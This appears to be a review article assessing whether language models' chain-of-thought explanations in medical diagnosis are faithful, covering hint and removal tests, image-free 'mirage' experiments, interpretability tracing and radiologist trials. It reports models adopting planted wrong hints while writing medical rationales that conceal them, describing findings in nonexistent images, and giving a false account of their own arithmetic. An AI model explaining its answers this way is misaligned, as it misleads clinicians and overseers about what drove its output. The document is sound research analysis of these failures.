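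Both tests predate their use in medicine. Turpin and colleagues (2023) rearranged multiple-choice options so that the correct one was always in the same position, then tested two early models, GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0, with a wrong answer in that position. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports that the models often chose the wrong answer. Accuracy fell by as much as 36 per cent on a set of tasks, and the chains of thought gave reasons for the wrong answers but never referred to position. Chen and colleagues (2025) put an explicit answer into the prompts of newer models trained to reason at length. Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged this answer about 25 per cent of the time and DeepSeek-R1 about 39 per cent.

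Other researchers have deleted steps from the chain of thought. In an example that Barez and colleagues take from Lanham and colleagues, a model still gave 12 as the square root of 144 after the step "144 = 12 × 12" was deleted. Deleting a step tests whether it contributed to the answer. In the medical studies, researchers have mostly tested the contribution of findings instead, by deleting them from the patient's case.

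### Three commercial models on 100 exam questions

*Faithful or Just Plausible?* (Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues, 2026) applied both tests to ChatGPT-5, Claude 4.1 Opus and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which newer models have since replaced. The tests used 100 questions from MedQA, a collection modeled on the United States medical licensing exam. Each question describes a patient and offers five answers.

For the removal test, each model gave an answer and up to five reasoning steps, and each step had to include an exact quotation from the question. The researchers replaced one quotation at a time with the word REDACTED and ran the question again. For the hint test, they added a line such as "Hint: the correct answer is B", which was sometimes true and sometimes false. A third test, similar to Turpin's, gave the model three solved examples whose correct answer was always B, then asked a question whose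 correct answer was a different letter.

| Per cent | ChatGPT-5 | Claude 4.1 Opus | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct on unchanged questions | 92 | 86 | 89 |
| Removals that changed the answer | 10 | 12 | 11 |
| Chose the wrong answer named in a hint | 74 | 80 | 85 |
| Explanations that mentioned the wrong hint | 0 | 51 | 0 |
| Chose B wrongly after three examples with answer B | 2 | 2 | 1 |

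Wrong hints reduced ChatGPT's accuracy to 26 per cent, Claude's to 20 and Gemini's to 13, although all three could answer most of the questions without hints. A reader of ChatGPT's or Gemini's explanations would have seen two to four sentences of medical argument for the wrong answer and no sign that it came from the hint.

When the hint was wrong, Claude's explanations mentioned it about half the time. Claude chose the hinted answer in 80 per cent of cases, whether or not its explanation mentioned the hint. When the hint was correct, Claude's explanations never mentioned it, but this omission is less serious because the correct hint changed Claude's answer in only 11 of the 100 questions.

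These figures may not apply directly to a hospital. A line stating the correct answer looks like an instruction from whoever set the question, and developers train these models to follow instructions. A referring doctor's "?PE" is more tentative. The researchers also counted mentions with a program that searched for phrases such as "based on the hint". It would have missed explanations that said "the answer you gave", so the true rates may be somewhat higher. They checked a sample by hand and found no disagreements, so a large undercount is unlikely.

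The position of the answer had almost no effect, in contrast to Turpin's results. No explanation mentioned position, but leaving out a factor is unfaithful only if the factor influenced the answer, so researchers have to show that influence before they can count the omission as unfaithful. Afolabi and colleagues suggest that newer models may be more robust, or that the questions may have been fairly easy. The cue was also weak, since it consisted of only three examples.

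In the same paper, five doctors rated the three models' replies to 30 medical questions that members of the public had posted online. They found invented facts in at most 0.7 per cent of any model's replies, and ten laypeople rated all three models favourably. These were different questions and contained no planted hints, so the ratings cannot show whether the doctors would have noticed when a reply left out something that caused the model's answer. However, a well-written reply would have given them no reason to look for such an omission.

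### Why a real reason can look idle

The removal test can miss reasons that the model relied on, because the question may give the same information elsewhere. It therefore does not establish that about 90 per cent of the reasons played no part in the model's answers. The researchers' own worked example shows the problem. It concerns a six-month-old boy with recurrent bacterial infections, light skin and silver hair, whose white blood cells contain large pockets of microbes. The answer is Chediak-Higashi syndrome, a rare inherited disorder of the immune system. The model's first step quoted "recurrent bacterial infections", and the researchers blacked out that phrase. But the next sentence of the question still said that he had been in hospital several times because of his bacterial infections, so the model could have relied heavily on the infections and still given the same answer.

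Even without such repetition, a good diagnosis usually rests on more evidence than it needs. A simple program might diagnose Addison's disease whenever a patient has at least three of five findings: low sodium, high potassium, darkened skin, low cortisol and high ACTH. If a patient has all five, deleting any one leaves four, and the diagnosis stays the same. The removal test would score every finding as unused, even though the program used only those findings. Deleting three at once would change the diagnosis and show that the program relied on them. A careful doctor's explanation would probably also score badly if researchers removed her reasons one at a time.

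Jiang, Ibrahim and Teo (2026) make the same objection in *A Rubric Landscape for Evaluating Clinical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, that removing single steps cannot show whether a reason is unnecessary or is duplicated by other content. Afolabi and colleagues accept that their figure is a lower bound on the reasons' influence. The test also records only the chosen letter, so if deleting the silver hair had lowered the model's probability for Chediak-Higashi syndrome from 99 per cent to 70, the test would have recorded "no change".

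A second finding needs more caution than the first. Afolabi and colleagues report that removals helped more often than they harmed, which they take as likely, though not definitive, evidence of unfaithfulness. The damage rate, the share of removals that made a correct answer wrong, was 5 per cent for ChatGPT, 11 per cent for Claude and 9 per cent for Gemini. The rescue rate, the share that made a wrong answer correct, was 31, 14 and 22 per cent respectively.

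The rescue rates are higher, but they come from very few questions, since ChatGPT had only 8 wrong answers to rescue, Gemini 11 and Claude 14. For ChatGPT, removals gained about 2.5 answers (31 per cent of 8) and lost about 4.6 (5 per cent of 92). Overall, removals did more harm than good, and ChatGPT's average accuracy fell from 92 to 90 per cent. The same calculation for Claude gives a fall of about 7.5 points, which agrees with the 8 points in the paper's results table but not with the 1 point in its main text.

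Models also tend to be less certain about questions they get wrong, so any disturbance might change their answer. The researchers could have estimated how much this contributes to the rescue rate by rerunning the unchanged questions, or by blacking out phrases that the explanations had not cited. They report neither comparison but call for further controls.

### Correct answers and changeable answers

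*Right Answer, Wrong Reason* (Bolla, Purkayastha and Nandi, 2026) applied a similar removal test to six models, using 150 MedQA questions. Two of the models, MedGemma and OpenBioLLM, had special training in medicine. The researchers used three measures.

- The Explanation Stability Index is the average similarity in meaning between a model's explanations when it answers the same question ten times.
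- The Causal Faithfulness Score, or CFS, is the share of cited clinical concepts whose removal from the question changes the answer.
- The Perturbation Stability Score concerns rewording. GPT-4o-mini rewrote each question in three ways, with instructions to keep all the clinical details, and the researchers counted how often the answer stayed the same.

In symbols, if C is the set of cited concepts and A(q) the answer to question q,

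CFS = (number of concepts c in C for which A(q without c) ≠ A(q)) / (number of concepts in C).

A model that cites five concepts and changes its answer when one of them is removed scores 0.2. The average over all models and questions was 0.233. Correct answers averaged 0.212 and incorrect ones 0.398, a difference the researchers call the correctness paradox. They suspect that models often reach correct answers by a shortcut and then add plausible clinical language.

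The pattern does appear in the data, but it has at least two other possible explanations. One is that an easy question often contains several clues to the right answer, so removing one makes no difference, as with the program for Addison's disease. Scores did rise with difficulty. MiniMax, for example, scored 0.035 on easy questions and 0.382 on hard ones, though only 23 questions counted as hard.

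The other explanation is that wrong answers are less stable. Suppose a model chooses one answer in 95 per cent of runs and a second answer in the rest. Two runs of the same question will then differ 2 × 0.95 × 0.05 = 9.5 per cent of the time. If the split is 60 to 40, they will differ 48 per cent of the time, so removing an irrelevant word could give a "causal" score of 0.48. Bolla and colleagues found that the more consistently a model answered a question, the lower its CFS, with a correlation of −0.466. They conclude that consistency is a misleading sign of faithfulness, but the same correlation would appear if unstable answers were inflating the score.

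Their rewording test gives a rough idea of how serious this problem is. Rewording should not change a diagnosis, so the share of answers it does change is a baseline for the share that removals change.

| Model | Accuracy | Answers changed by removing a cited concept | Answers changed by rewording | CFS, correct answers | CFS, wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (32B version) | 82% | 33% | 14% | 0.30 | 0.52 |
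| MedGemma | 87% | 23% | 10% | 0.21 | 0.36 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 79% | 25% | 16% | 0.23 | 0.35 |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 83% | 13% | 14% | 0.09 | 0.41 |
| GLM-4.7-Flash | 72% | 28% | 30% | 0.20 | 0.50 |
| OpenBioLLM | 55% | 28% | 51% | 0.25 | 0.32 |

For DeepSeek-R1, MedGemma and GPT-4o-mini, removing a concept changed the answer clearly more often than rewording the question did, so at least some of the concepts they cited probably mattered. For the other three models, removing a concept had no more effect than rewording. The comparison is imperfect because rewording alters the whole question and may accidentally change its content. Still, OpenBioLLM's CFS of 0.28 is hard to interpret when about half its answers changed after a rewrite meant to preserve the case.

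In one of the paper's examples, GPT-4o-mini cited five concepts for a newborn with a cleft palate and a heart defect. Its answer changed after three of the five removals, for a score of 0.60, but it also changed after one of the three rewordings. Two of the three concepts that the researchers counted as causal were "DiGeorge syndrome" and "hypoparathyroidism". Both are conclusions about the baby rather than findings in the paper's summary of the case, so it is unclear what removing them from the question involved.

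The most troubling result may be how much the cited concepts varied. When a model answered the same question repeatedly, the lists of key concepts from two runs overlapped by an average of only 3 to 13 per cent. Different models agreed on 81 per cent of answers but shared less than 9 per cent of their cited concepts. A doctor who asks a second model for confirmation may therefore get the same diagnosis with an almost entirely different justification. Some of this variation may be in wording, since a strict comparison would count "cleft palate" and "facial malformation" as different concepts, and the full explanations were much more alike than the lists. Bolla and colleagues describe their tests as evidence about the models' behaviour, and say that the score may under- or overestimate how much a model used a concept.

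### Hints that look like clinical information

The hints in the first study were blunt. *MedOmni-45°* (Ji, Guo and colleagues, 2025) had earlier tested a wider range on seven models, using 1,804 multiple-choice questions. Its seven kinds of hint included appealing to a clinical guideline, giving the user's own suggestion, highlighting an option, citing a doubtful source, and referring to an answer the model had supposedly given before. Each kind was used to point to two different options, and the experiment produced over 189,000 responses. A language model judged whether each explanation acknowledged the hint, and people checked some of its judgments.

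Scores for acknowledging hints varied greatly by model and type of hint. QwQ-32B, an openly available reasoning model, scored up to 84 per cent, while GPT-4o, the most accurate of the seven models, scored only 20 to 30 per cent. The average score was below 10 per cent for hints hidden in structured data and hints about a supposed earlier answer. This matters for hospital records, which are full of structured data and earlier diagnoses copied forward.

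The printed formula for the score is hard to reconcile with the reported results. It counts an explanation as faithful only if the model switched to the hinted answer and acknowledged the hint, then averages over all the questions. QwQ-32B could therefore score 84 per cent only if it followed at least 84 per cent of the hints, yet Ji and colleagues report that it resisted hints better than average. The figures make sense only if they are percentages of the answers that switched.

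On the questions that required reasoning, how well a model resisted hints was almost unrelated to how often its explanations mentioned them (the correlation across models was −0.03). GPT-4o resisted hints better than the openly available models did, but when it followed one, its explanation usually left the hint out. A hospital that chose a model for its resistance to misleading suggestions would still know little about whether its explanations disclose what influenced its answers.

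### Findings in images that nobody supplied

A more drastic removal test takes away the whole image. In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) asked models questions about images without attaching any. The questions covered 20 categories, some medical, and the models included GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5. Every model confidently described visual details in more than 60 per cent of cases on average. When the researchers added instructions typical of benchmark testing, the rate for most models rose to between 90 and 100 per cent.

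They then asked Gemini 3 Pro for a diagnosis from a chest X-ray, brain scan, heart tracing, pathology slide and skin photograph, 200 times for each type of image, without providing any images. The model often answered "normal" or gave no diagnosis, but overall it named diseases more often. These included melanoma and a type of heart attack that needs immediate treatment. A doctor could therefore receive a detailed description of a melanoma if a photograph of a mole failed to upload.

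This is a very clear case of an unfaithful explanation, because the text attributes the diagnosis to features of an image when there was no image. The descriptions also looked no different from those the models wrote about real images, so a radiologist could not tell the two apart by reading them.

The experiment does not establish that models ignore images when they have them. To investigate that question, Asadi and colleagues compared scores with and without images on six benchmarks, three of them medical. Without images, four leading models kept on average 70 to 80 per cent of their usual accuracy, with the medical benchmarks at the upper end. Random guessing explains part of this. On a test with four options, it scores 25 per cent, which is 42 per cent of the score of a model that gets 60 per cent right. But much of the remaining accuracy must come from clues in the questions. The researchers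 trained a small text-only model on questions about chest X-rays. On new questions from the same benchmark, it outperformed the leading models and beat the radiologists by more than 10 per cent. Although it had never processed an X-ray, its explanations were sometimes indistinguishable from the reference ones.

A hospital could adapt this test for its own system by running a set of cases with and without the images. If the diagnoses hardly change, the system is taking them from the accompanying text, and any description of an image finding, such as an opacity at the left base, deserves little weight. Afolabi's and Bolla's tests need careful interpretation because they remove so little. Removing the whole image avoids the problem of duplicated evidence within it.

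### Tracing a diagnosis inside the model

All these tests compare inputs with outputs. Researchers with access to a model's internals can also follow the computation between the two. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), who worked at Anthropic, did this for the company's small commercial model Claude 3.5 Haiku in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*. Their method looks for features, which are patterns of internal activity that correspond to recognisable concepts, and maps how these influence one another. Anthropic says such a map can "trace the chain of intermediate steps" from a prompt to a response (quoted in Willison, 2025, *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model*).

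In one of their cases, the model had to suggest what further symptom to ask about in a pregnant patient. Her symptoms activated features for pre-eclampsia, a dangerous condition of pregnancy that involves high blood pressure, and at the same time features for gallbladder and bile-duct disease, the main alternative. The pre-eclampsia features in turn activated features for other signs that would confirm the diagnosis, including disturbed vision and protein in the urine, which corresponded to the model's two most likely replies.

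A map like this is a hypothesis about the computation, so it needs testing. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, the researchers switched features off, or otherwise altered them, to see whether the effects matched the map. When they suppressed the pre-eclampsia features, the features for its associated symptoms also became less active. The model then became most likely to suggest asking about poor appetite, which is common in gallbladder disease.

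This removal test inside the model has an important advantage over deleting a finding from the case, which may leave the same information elsewhere in the text. Suppressing the internal representation of pre-eclampsia acts directly on the intermediate diagnosis, which the prompt never mentioned. The result is good evidence that in this case the model formed something like a diagnosis, kept an alternative active and used the leading diagnosis to choose its question. A narrative saying "I suspect pre-eclampsia, so I would ask about her vision" would have been at least partly faithful.

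One traced case cannot show how often this happens. The researchers examined a single model, and it might have used a shortcut for another patient. They also traced how it chose a question, whereas checking a narrative would mean comparing each of its claims with the map. The same model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, has given an inaccurate account of its own arithmetic. Barez and colleagues describe how it added 36 and 59 by combining ordinary calculation with a kind of lookup table for sums of roughly that size. When asked how it had found the answer, it described the standard school method of adding the digits and carrying the one.

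Almost nobody has extended this work to clinical reasoning. Jiang and colleagues found no clinical study that intervened on a model's internal representations, and only one, Afolabi's, that used a removal test. Their review is selective and omits Bolla's paper, which appeared shortly before they finished the review.

### Whether an incomplete chain of thought can still inform

Barez and colleagues conclude from such findings that a chain of thought is not enough to explain a model's answer unless someone has checked it by other means. They set four conditions for a faithful chain of thought. Its steps must make a difference to the conclusion, the conclusion must depend on those steps, the chain must include all the critical causes, and its reasoning must meet the standards of its field. They treat the last condition less strictly because a model may reason badly.

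They also think the problem has a structural cause. A language model carries out many computations in parallel, but a chain of thought is a single sequence of sentences, so it can describe at most part of what happened. A model may also reach an answer by several routes at once, with one taking over if another fails. That would explain why deleting a step so often changes nothing. The researchers count such a step as failing their first condition, but this seems too strict. If either of two routes is enough to produce the answer, deleting one leaves the answer unchanged, so their condition would imply that neither route caused it.

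To show that the issue has practical consequences, they used GPT-4o to classify 1,000 recent papers about chain of thought, and also checked the papers from high-stakes fields by hand. In 21.7 per cent of the papers, a central claim depended on the chain of thought reflecting the model's real computation. This was true of 14 of the 35 medical papers.

Levy, Elyoseph and colleagues (2025), in *State over Tokens*, describe how a chain of thought can be essential to an answer without explaining how the model reached it. They imagine someone who solves a problem on a whiteboard while her memory is wiped every ten seconds. Each time, she can read the board and add one word. She will write whatever helps her continue, but most of her thinking will never reach the board, and she may use abbreviations that mean something different to an onlooker. Erasing the board would ruin her calculation, but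 a visitor would be wrong to read it as a full account of her thinking. A language model is in a similar position, because the text is all it carries from one step to the next.

The usual reply is that an explanation can be useful without being complete. Barez and colleagues discuss a medical example in which a model copies a diagnosis from similar cases in its training data, then justifies it with textbook medicine. A doctor can still check the justification, and Fok and Weld think being able to check it matters most for a single decision. Barez and colleagues respond that the doctor may come to trust the system too much, and that the textbook justification may hide an error that recurs in other patients.

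A stronger reply is that models need the chain of thought for hard problems. If a model cannot reach the answer in one step, it has to write down intermediate results and use them, so the text is likely to contain real causes of the answer. Researchers who monitor AI systems for misconduct rely on this, and they do not need a complete account, because one revealing sentence may be enough. Exam questions might therefore make medical explanations look worse than they are. A model that gets 90 per cent of them right may recognise many of the answers at once, whereas a long and contradictory hospital record might force it to work through the evidence. Bolla's higher scores on hard questions are consistent with this, but unstable answers would also produce them. Nobody has yet run a removal test on long records with free-text diagnoses, where the argument would matter most to doctors.

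Barez and colleagues describe a chain of thought that omits a shortcut as "lossy, not false" and potentially useful after validation, but they consider one that rationalises a biased answer actively misleading. The two can look identical to a clinician. To judge whether an unmentioned factor influenced the answer, she needs to know how often the system's explanations mention that factor when it does influence the answer.

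Suppose a doctor thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that a referral note determined the diagnosis, and the explanation does not mention the note. Assume for simplicity that the system's explanations never cite the note when it had no influence. If they mention a real influence 84 per cent of the time, the best score in Ji's study, the omission lowers her estimate to 0.16/(0.16 + 1), or about 14 per cent. If they mention it 25 per cent of the time, as Claude 3.7 Sonnet's did in Chen's experiment, her estimate falls only to 43 per cent. If they never mention it, as with ChatGPT and Gemini in Afolabi's study, her estimate stays at 50 per cent. A hospital could measure how often explanations mention a real influence by planting false suspicions in test referrals. Without that measurement, a doctor cannot know which estimate applies.

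## An experiment giving radiologists step-by-step reasoning

Experiments can measure how explanations affect clinicians' diagnoses, whether or not the explanations are faithful. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) gave radiologists advice from GPT-4 in three formats, and those who received step-by-step reasoning diagnosed the most cases correctly. The researchers concluded that the reasoning had helped radiologists catch the model's errors, but their data give little support to that explanation.

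### Twenty cases and three kinds of advice

The 20 cases came from the *New England Journal of Medicine*'s Image Challenge, a public collection of diagnostic puzzles. Each had a description of about 55 words and one or two CT or MRI images. The journal's readers choose from a list of answers, but the radiologists had to type a diagnosis, and only fully correct diagnoses counted.

Of 156 US radiologists who agreed to take part, 101 finished and met the criteria. They averaged 13.6 years of medical experience. The researchers had randomly assigned them to four groups, and everyone diagnosed the same 20 cases online. Of the 101, 24 had no AI advice, 24 saw a short answer from GPT-4, 30 saw a list of five possible diagnoses with the most likely first, and 23 saw a chain of thought. GPT-4 had produced the advice from the case descriptions and images, and the researchers left its mistakes in.

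The paper prints all three outputs for one patient, a 59-year-old woman with pain in an eye that had been blind for years. Scans had found a mass in the eye socket, masses in the liver, enlarged lymph nodes and abnormal vertebrae. She had uveal melanoma, a cancer that starts inside the eye. The short answer was metastatic cancer, "possibly from a choroidal melanoma", which is a type of uveal melanoma. The list of five diagnoses began with metastatic carcinoma and did not include melanoma. The chain of thought gave metastatic ocular melanoma, with six supporting points.

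In this case the short answer includes three brief paragraphs of reasons, although the abstract describes it as a diagnosis without explanation. Short answers averaged 63 words and chains of thought 189, so the experiment compared a short explanation with one about three times as long. The chain of thought begins with its diagnosis, so its reasons are a justification written afterwards. Every patient finding they cite was already in the description. One point is headed "Pathological Confirmation", but the description gives no laboratory result and mentions only that surgeons removed the eye to obtain tissue.

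### The main result

| Comparison | Difference in accuracy, percentage points | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Chain of thought against no AI | 12.2 | 5.3 to 19.2 |
| Chain of thought against short answer | 7.2 | 0.3 to 14.2 |
| Chain of thought against list | 9.7 | 3.2 to 16.3 |
| Short answer against no AI | 5.0 | −1.8 to 11.8 |
| List against no AI | 2.5 | −4.0 to 9.0 |

There is fairly strong evidence that chain-of-thought advice is better than no advice. Its advantage over the short answer is much less certain, since the interval for the difference nearly reaches zero. GPT-4 alone outscored every group of radiologists, so on these cases they would have done better by copying its answers.

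The chain-of-thought group rated its advice about as helpful as the groups given the other two formats rated theirs, so a hospital that chose a format by asking its radiologists how helpful they found it would have missed the differences in accuracy.

### Did the reasoning expose errors?

Spitzer and colleagues measured adherence, the share of answers in which the radiologist's diagnosis matched GPT-4's. They also judged whether each explanation was correct.

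| Radiologists' answers that matched GPT-4's diagnosis | Short answer | List of five | Chain of thought |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis right, explanation right | 90.1% | 87.7% | 90.8% |
| Diagnosis right, explanation wrong | 81.2% | 75.0% | 94.0% |
| Diagnosis wrong, explanation right | 25.0% | 63.3% | no such cases |
| Diagnosis wrong, explanation wrong | 30.6% | 80.0% | 30.4% |

Radiologists given a chain of thought followed wrong diagnoses far less often than those given a list, but no less often than those given a short answer. With the rows combined according to group size, radiologists followed 28 of 92 wrong diagnoses (30 per cent) when given a chain of thought and 34 of 120 (28 per cent) when given a short answer. LMU Klinikum (2026), the Munich hospital where several of the researchers work, warned in its news release that short answers and unelaborated lists can foster misplaced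 confidence, but the adherence data support that warning only for lists.

When GPT-4 was right, radiologists gave the same diagnosis in 340 of 368 answers (92 per cent) when shown a chain of thought and in 320 of 360 (89 per cent) when shown a short answer. In both groups, they were about three times as likely to give GPT-4's diagnosis when it was right as when it was wrong. The longer explanation made them slightly more likely to agree with GPT-4, but their agreement was no better a sign that the diagnosis was right.

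The same counts account for the whole 7.2-point advantage. Answers that matched a correct AI diagnosis made up 73.9 per cent of all answers in the chain-of-thought group (340 of 460) and 66.7 per cent in the short-answer group (320 of 480). That difference is also 7.2 points, so better detection of errors explains none of the advantage.

The percentages imply that half of the 16 right diagnoses came with an explanation the researchers judged wrong, and radiologists in the chain-of-thought group accepted these about as often as the other eight. If they had been checking the reasoning step by step, the mistakes should have led some of them to reject the diagnosis. Perhaps they compared the diagnosis with the images and paid little attention to the text. That is sensible when the diagnosis is right and the explanation is wrong, but it means their accuracy is poor evidence that they used the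 explanation.

Adherence is also an imperfect measure of influence, because a radiologist who would have given the same diagnosis without help counts as having followed the advice. The researchers did not ask for a diagnosis before showing GPT-4's. *Evaluation of large language models for diagnostic impression generation from brain MRI* reports a comparison that included diagnoses made without AI. With support from the model DeepSeek-R1, radiologists changed their diagnoses in 128 of 500 cases, 104 times for the better and 24 times for the worse. Similar figures from the GPT-4 experiment would have shown how often a chain of thought helped a radiologist avoid an error and how often it caused one.

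A study of chest imaging gives a further reason to doubt that better reasoning makes errors easier to see. According to the radiology news site AuntMinnie, in *Model confidence, reader expertise affect reader-LLM collaboration*, Jiyoung Song and colleagues had 10 readers assess 100 cases with advice from OpenAI models. When the written rationale was better, readers rejected fewer right suggestions but also accepted more wrong ones (odds ratio 1.71). One patient had a solitary fibrous tumour of the membrane around the lung, but the model suggested a different tumour, synovial sarcoma. Its rationale scored 4 out of 5 for quality, and four of five readers accepted the suggestion. Readers with more expertise accepted fewer wrong suggestions. The researchers did not assign the quality of the rationales at random, so the best-argued mistakes may also have been the ones closest to the truth.

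### One extra correct diagnosis

GPT-4 was right in 16 of the 20 cases when it wrote a chain of thought and in 15 when it gave a short answer. The chain-of-thought group therefore received more accurate advice as well as longer explanations.

A rough calculation shows how much this could matter. Radiologists in the short-answer group accepted 89 per cent of right diagnoses. If GPT-4 had been right in one more of their 20 cases and they had accepted its diagnosis at the same rate, their score would have risen by 0.89/20, or about 4.4 percentage points. The gain would be smaller if some of them had already solved the case despite the wrong advice. The group scored below GPT-4's 75 per cent, and 66.7 points of its score came from accepting right diagnoses, so radiologists can have solved at most a third of the cases GPT-4 got wrong. If they had solved a third, the gain would be about 2.8 points.

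So one extra correct diagnosis could explain between 2.8 and 4.4 of the 7.2 points, or roughly 40 to 60 per cent. The rest is well within the study's margin of error of about seven points either way.

Spitzer and colleagues defend the difference in GPT-4's accuracy as a strength of the design, since a hospital that asks for step-by-step reasoning also gets the diagnoses that come with it. This is reasonable if the hospital only wants to choose a prompt. But if the benefit comes from better diagnoses, the hospital could ask for the reasoning, hide it from its radiologists and keep much of the gain. It is also unclear whether the prompt improved GPT-4's accuracy. A difference of one case in 20 could easily be due to chance (P = 0.705), and the researchers ran the model at a setting that lets its answers vary from one run to the next.

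### The researchers' adjustments

Several further analyses in the paper try to separate the effect of the format from other influences. One, which adjusts for the radiologists' experience, computer skills and similar characteristics, puts the chain-of-thought group 15.1 points above the group without AI (95 per cent interval 7.0 to 23.2). The comparison with the short answer is less clear because the paper gives the same estimate, 7.0 points (interval −0.9 to 14.9), for two different comparisons. The text describes it as the advantage of chain of thought over the short answer, no longer significant at the usual 5 per cent level. It may instead be the advantage of the short answer over no AI, in which case chain of thought led the short answer by 8.1 points.

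Another analysis adjusts for the length of GPT-4's output, the time radiologists took and the length of their answers. The advantage over no AI shrinks to 4.6 points (1.0 to 8.1) and the advantage over the short answer to 2.5. This adjustment may be too strict. If a good explanation works by making a radiologist spend longer on the case, adjusting for time removes part of the effect the researchers want to measure. Each format also had its own typical length, so the effects of length and format are hard to separate.

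The adjustment most favourable to the researchers' conclusion accounts for whether GPT-4's diagnosis and explanation were correct. With this adjustment, the odds of a correct answer were still about 1.66 times as high with a chain of thought as with a short answer (P = 0.016). For a case that 89 per cent of radiologists would get right with a short answer, that means a rise to 93 per cent. Even this may overstate the benefit of the chain of thought. The adherence percentages imply that GPT-4 gave a wrong explanation for 8 of its 16 right diagnoses in that format, compared with 2 of 15 in the short answers, perhaps because a longer text has more room for mistakes. If those mistakes hardly affected the radiologists, a model that assumes every wrong explanation does the same harm would overcorrect for them.

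For a more direct comparison, Spitzer and colleagues kept only the cases in which GPT-4's diagnosis and explanation were correct in all three formats or incorrect in all three, so that each group received equally good advice. They found no significant benefit from the chain of thought.

The sentence reporting the percentages is garbled, since it gives two figures for the short answer, 89.58 and 77.60, and then gives 77.60 again for the group without AI. The numbers make sense if 77.60 belongs only to the group without AI, and they then fit eight cases exactly:

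| Group | Correct answers on the matched cases | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 149 of 192 | 77.6% |
| Short answer | 172 of 192 | 89.6% |
| Chain of thought | 173 of 184 | 94.0% |
| List of five | 230 of 240 | 95.8% |

In this comparison, radiologists shown the chain of thought scored 4.4 points higher than those shown the short answer and almost 2 points lower than those shown the list. The researchers object that the comparison leaves out the cases where advice made the most difference. Their objection is fair because eight fairly easy cases could not reveal a modest benefit, and such high scores leave little room for one. But the advice was also most alike in these cases, so the study has no clear evidence that the format itself made radiologists more accurate than a short answer did. To get that evidence, researchers would have to show every group the same diagnoses and change only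 the text around them.

### Why a list of five might mislead

The poor result for lists is surprising, because doctors learn to consider several diagnoses so that they do not fix on the first one. Fok and Weld's maze with three exits also suggested that a person choosing among options needs an argument for each.

Spitzer and colleagues suggest that a list of named options makes doctors less likely to think of others. They cite 1978 research by Baruch Fischhoff and colleagues on fault trees, which are branching diagrams of the ways something can go wrong. They take it to show that the more possibilities people see, the more complete the set appears. The case of the woman with the eye tumour shows how this could happen, since her list compared five diagnoses and left out the right one. The researchers also blame a lack of explicit reasoning for each option, but the printed list gives reasons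 for or against all five.

The order of the diagnoses within each list may have mattered too. The right diagnosis appeared in 16 of the 20 lists but came first in only 13. A radiologist who took the first suggestion would have scored 65 per cent, compared with 80 per cent for one who copied the chain of thought. On the eight matched cases, where all three formats gave equally good advice, the list group did best.

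The adherence figures for lists have a further problem. The figures for right diagnoses are impossible with 30 radiologists and 13 cases but possible with 16 cases, so the researchers seem to have counted a list as right if the correct diagnosis was anywhere on it. The paper describes adherence as agreement with the first item. If agreement with any item counted instead, radiologists with a list had five chances to match a wrong suggestion while the others had one, and the rates of 63 and 80 per cent would exaggerate how much lists mislead radiologists. The idea that lists narrow a doctor's thinking is plausible, but this experiment tested it on at most a handful of wrong lists.

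### Faithfulness and hospital practice

The researchers judged whether explanations were medically correct. They did not remove findings or plant hints to see what had caused GPT-4's answers, and they acknowledge that other work has found explanations unfaithful to the model's decision. An accuracy gain of any size could occur even if the explanations had nothing to do with how GPT-4 reached its diagnoses.

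It is unclear how much GPT-4 used the images. The description of the woman with the eye tumour reported what her scans had found, and a model could have written all three outputs from it. *Assessing accuracy and legitimacy of multimodal large language models*, which tested models on Japan's radiology board examination, reports that OpenAI's o3 answered 67 per cent of questions correctly without the images and 72 per cent with them. Running GPT-4 on the 20 descriptions alone would have tested how much its outputs depended on the images.

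The cases also made explanations easier to check than they would be in a hospital. Each case described the patient in a few relevant sentences, whereas a radiologist at work may have years of records and earlier scans to search. Participants had no time limit and no patient depending on the answer. Of the 156 who agreed to take part, 42 did not finish. If more people dropped out of one group than another, the remaining groups may have differed in skill or patience.

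The experiment used a version of GPT-4 from February 2024, and in the Japanese tests every newer model outscored GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o. The paper dates the experiment to November and December 2025, but it must be older, because the researchers had already posted the same results in March 2025 in a preprint called *The Effect of Medical Explanations From Large Language Models on Diagnostic Decisions*. A current model would probably make fewer mistakes on these cases, but this experiment can't show whether radiologists would catch the remaining ones.

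## Experiments comparing written explanations with heat maps and bare predictions

*Fool Me Once* (Kayser, Menzat and colleagues, 2024) compared four versions of an AI system that diagnosed chest X-rays. All four gave the same diagnoses and differed only in whether they presented them alone, with a saliency map, with a written explanation, or with both.

The 85 participants were doctors and medical students who had learned to read chest X-rays but were not specialist radiologists. Each judged 80 X-rays, 20 with each version. They saw the image, some information about the patient and a single finding suggested by the AI, such as pneumonia, and answered whether the finding was not present, maybe present or definitely present. The researchers told them that each version used a different AI model, so that their opinion of one would not carry over to the next. In fact the same classifier made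 every prediction, and the researchers chose the cases so that it was right 70 per cent of the time. To keep participants attentive, they promised double pay to the best-performing fifth.

The type of generator that Kayser's group had proposed in 2022 produced the text. It explains whatever finding the classifier predicts, whether or not the finding is there. Grad-CAM, a widely used method, computed the saliency maps from the classifier itself.

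### Good explanations of wrong advice

Three radiologists decided whether each prediction was right. They also rated, on a scale from 1 to 7, how much correct information each explanation contained. An explanation of a wrong prediction could still score well if, for example, it accurately described a hazy area at the base of the lung but attributed it to the wrong disease. But explanations of wrong predictions generally scored much lower, so a participant who could judge the explanation had some evidence of whether the prediction was right.

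Kayser and colleagues divided the explanations at the median score and named the four possible combinations.

| | Explanation rated poor | Explanation rated good |
|---|---|---|
| AI wrong | Revealing | Misleading |
| AI right | Confusing | Convincing |

The paper illustrates each combination with a case. In the revealing case, the system wrongly suggested atelectasis, the collapse of part of a lung, and the poor explanations helped clinicians notice the mistake. In the misleading case, it wrongly suggested bleeding into the air sacs, and well-rated explanations led participants to agree. In the confusing case, it correctly recognised aspiration (inhaled food or fluid), but the explanations were so poor that participants did worse than with the prediction alone. In the convincing case, it correctly identified pneumonia and explained it well, and participants were very accurate, especially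 with text.

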